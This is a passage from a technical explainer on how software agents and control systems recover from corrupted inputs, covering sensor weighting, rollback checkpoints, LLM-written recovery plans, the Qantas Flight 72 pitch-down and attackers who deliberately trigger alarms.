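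Dubey tried automatic retries in 25 live runs with five kinds of injected fault. Retries fixed only one kind, an abrupt change of goal, and did so in four of five runs. When the tools were broken, retrying returned the same broken result. In looping runs, the benefit came from giving up after 10 steps instead of 30. When a result matches none of the forms its tool can return, Dubey's system escalates the problem instead of attempting a repair.

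If one retry fails, the agent should try to get the same fact from another source, which needn't be the same kind as the first. Lu and colleagues give the example of a car's camera, radar and laser scanner, which work differently but can all measure the distance to an obstacle.

### Dropping an input or predicting it

An agent can drop a suspect input or give it less weight. Suppose three of a car's wheel sensors report 20 metres a second and the fourth reports 28. The plain average is 22. Giving the fourth sensor a tenth of the normal weight lowers the average to 20.3, and dropping the sensor lowers it to 20. Reduced weight is useful when the agent isn't sure which sensor is wrong, but it offers little protection against extreme values. If the fourth sensor reported 1,000, the weighted average would still be about 52.

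Dropping an input also weakens the check. If an agent drops one of three level sensors and another then fails, it can't use a majority vote to tell which of the remaining two is wrong.

If no other sensor is available, the agent can use the model's prediction for a while, as the driving agents described earlier did with corrupted camera frames. The prediction has to start from a good estimate. In the tank with the 0.05 metre offset, the observer's estimate is already 0.034 metres too high after five corrupted readings, and a prediction that starts from that estimate will keep the error.

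The agent should save its estimates regularly so that, after an alarm, it can go back to one from before the corruption began and update it using the flows recorded since. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls this roll-forward recovery, and reports that in earlier work on linear systems it predicted the state better than a Kalman filter when sensors were faulty. The saved estimates must be out of the attacker's reach and go back to before the corruption began. A CUSUM can take 38 checks on average to detect a small shift, so if the agent keeps only the last ten minutes of estimates, all of them may be corrupted by the time of the alarm.

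The prediction then gets steadily less reliable. With the deposits described earlier, the predicted level is 0.095 metres too low after an hour and 0.38 after four. An agent with 0.1 metres to spare can therefore rely on the prediction for about an hour. During that hour, the agent can't detect anything new that affects the level, such as a leak, because it has no level reading to compare with the prediction. The agent should set a time limit when it starts relying on the prediction, and stop filling when the limit expires.

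### Rolling back and trying again

If the alarm comes after the agent has used the bad information, the agent can return to an earlier point in the task and continue from there. Dubey tested this on 55 failed runs that the fixed checks had flagged. Each run went back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the model continued live from there. Dubey repeated each rerun three times and compared adding various instructions with rerunning the model without them.

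| What the agent was told | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just run again | 16% |
| Which check had failed | 45% |
| To check its work again | 36% |
| What the check had found, with the values | 36% |
| To use its calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check was the only instruction whose advantage over a plain rerun held up after Dubey corrected for multiple comparisons. Over all 120 runs, it raised task success from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It didn't turn any correct runs into failures, because the checks hadn't flagged any correct runs.

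Giving the agent the values worked no better than only naming the failed check, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. The recovered runs therefore didn't depend on giving the agent the answer. But most of these errors were the agent's own mistakes, which a careful second attempt can correct, unlike a false balance from a tool.

Rolling back the record doesn't undo what the agent has done in the world. If it has already sent a refund, repeating the step could send a second one. The safest place for a checkpoint is just before an action the agent can't reverse, with the checks finished before the agent acts.

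### Planning a recovery or stopping safely

After a fault, a physical system may need a new plan as well as a corrected reading. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, had language models write such plans for a simulated mixing plant and a simulated chemical reactor. Ordinary code tested each plan in a simulator and rejected any that broke a safety limit. After a rejection, the model received the reasons and tried again. If it found no acceptable plan in time, a fixed safety procedure took over.

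GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run on the mixing plant and in 28 of 30 on the reactor. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, did worse. With a faulty sensor in the mixing plant, it failed in four of ten runs because it sent the liquid through a bypass even though the normal route still worked. In that scenario, feedback fixed only a third of the runs that needed correction.

Recovery took about 30 to 55 seconds on average, which may be fast enough for a tank where conditions change slowly but not for an aircraft. The researchers also assumed that the monitoring software had already identified the fault, and the simulator could test plans only against faults that someone had modelled.

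Every response to an alarm needs a fallback and a deadline for starting it. A payment agent could leave the payment unsent. A self-driving car could park on the shoulder, which may require a separate controller that doesn't use the suspect sensor. If the agent asks a person and nobody answers by the deadline, it should carry out the fallback, not the original action.

### Qantas Flight 72

The response to an alarm can cause an accident. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched nose down at 37,000 feet, throwing people who weren't strapped in against the ceiling. The sudden movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) identified the cause in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

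Three units on the aircraft supplied the angle of attack, the same measurement that two blocked sensors got wrong on the A321 described earlier. One of them had begun to mix brief, false spikes with correct values. The flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared each with the median of all three. They responded to a disagreement as follows:

1. If unit 1 or unit 2 was too far from the median, they ignored both readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
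2. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next readings without checking whether either was too far from the median.

A single short spike was harmless because it ended before the computers checked again. But if a second spike was present exactly as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it as valid, because each spike was too short for them to reject the unit. In the manufacturer's reconstruction, unit 1 read 50.6 degrees at that moment and unit 2 read 2.3, so the value in use jumped from 2.3 degrees to 26. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch.

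The computers had filtered out almost all the other spikes. The designers had added the 1.2-second hold in a redesign after a 1991 test flight, when two sensors on one side of an aircraft were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the other side. They considered 1.2 seconds the longest time that the aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring. They also considered spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the new design could handle them.

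The ATSB advises designers to examine how different inputs affect each mode of operation, especially when the system switches between modes. For this hold, a tester could have injected two half-second spikes and varied the time between their starts from 0.6 to 3 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. Several of these 25 runs would have had a spike present at 1.2 seconds. The ATSB accepts that such a search is difficult for a whole flight control system, but considers it more justifiable for a small change like this one. The fault was extremely rare, with no other known case of such a pitch-down in 28 million flight hours.

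Airbus removed the hold. The new software also rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings keep jumping. A software agent that ignores a tool for ten minutes after an alarm, then accepts its next output unchecked, has the same flaw as the old design. The agent should check that output as strictly as any other, and wait until several outputs have passed before relying on the tool again.

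The accident also shows why an agent that asks a person for help should name the suspect input and suggest what to do about it. The pilots had two minutes between the first false data and the pitch-down, but they faced a stream of changing messages and false stall warnings, with no instruction among them to switch off the faulty unit's air data. When the same fault occurred on another A330 that December, the crew had a new procedure and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds.

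### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker may want to trigger the alarm, which is much easier than avoiding it because any absurd value will do. If the tank agent closes the inlet for an hour after every alarm, one absurd reading an hour will stop the filling completely. If each held payment costs $2, an attacker who triggers 1,000 alarms a day costs the company $2,000 a day. The hold-or-act rule doesn't prevent this, because the input really is corrupted and the attacker wants the delay.

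The attacker may also want the agent to switch to a weaker source. Suppose the attacker controls the tank's inlet meter but can only jam the level sensor, making it give wild readings. The agent drops the level sensor and predicts the level from the flows. The attacker then makes the meter report an inflow equal to the outflow, as in the undetectable attack described earlier. This time the attacker doesn't need to fake matching level readings, because the agent has stopped using the sensor that could expose the false inflow.

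*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) addresses a similar danger in systems that move between a fixed set of states. Some routes back to normal operation pass through states where the attacker can interfere again. The method searches for a route that avoids those states, but such a route doesn't always exist.

Designers can give attackers less reason to provoke alarms by reducing the agent's authority while it uses a backup source, for example by lowering its limit on refunds. An alarm should stop only the actions that depend on the suspect input, and repeated alarms from the same source should bring in a technician instead of triggering the same automatic response. Testers should also try to set off alarms, then record how long the agent stops working and which sources it falls back on.
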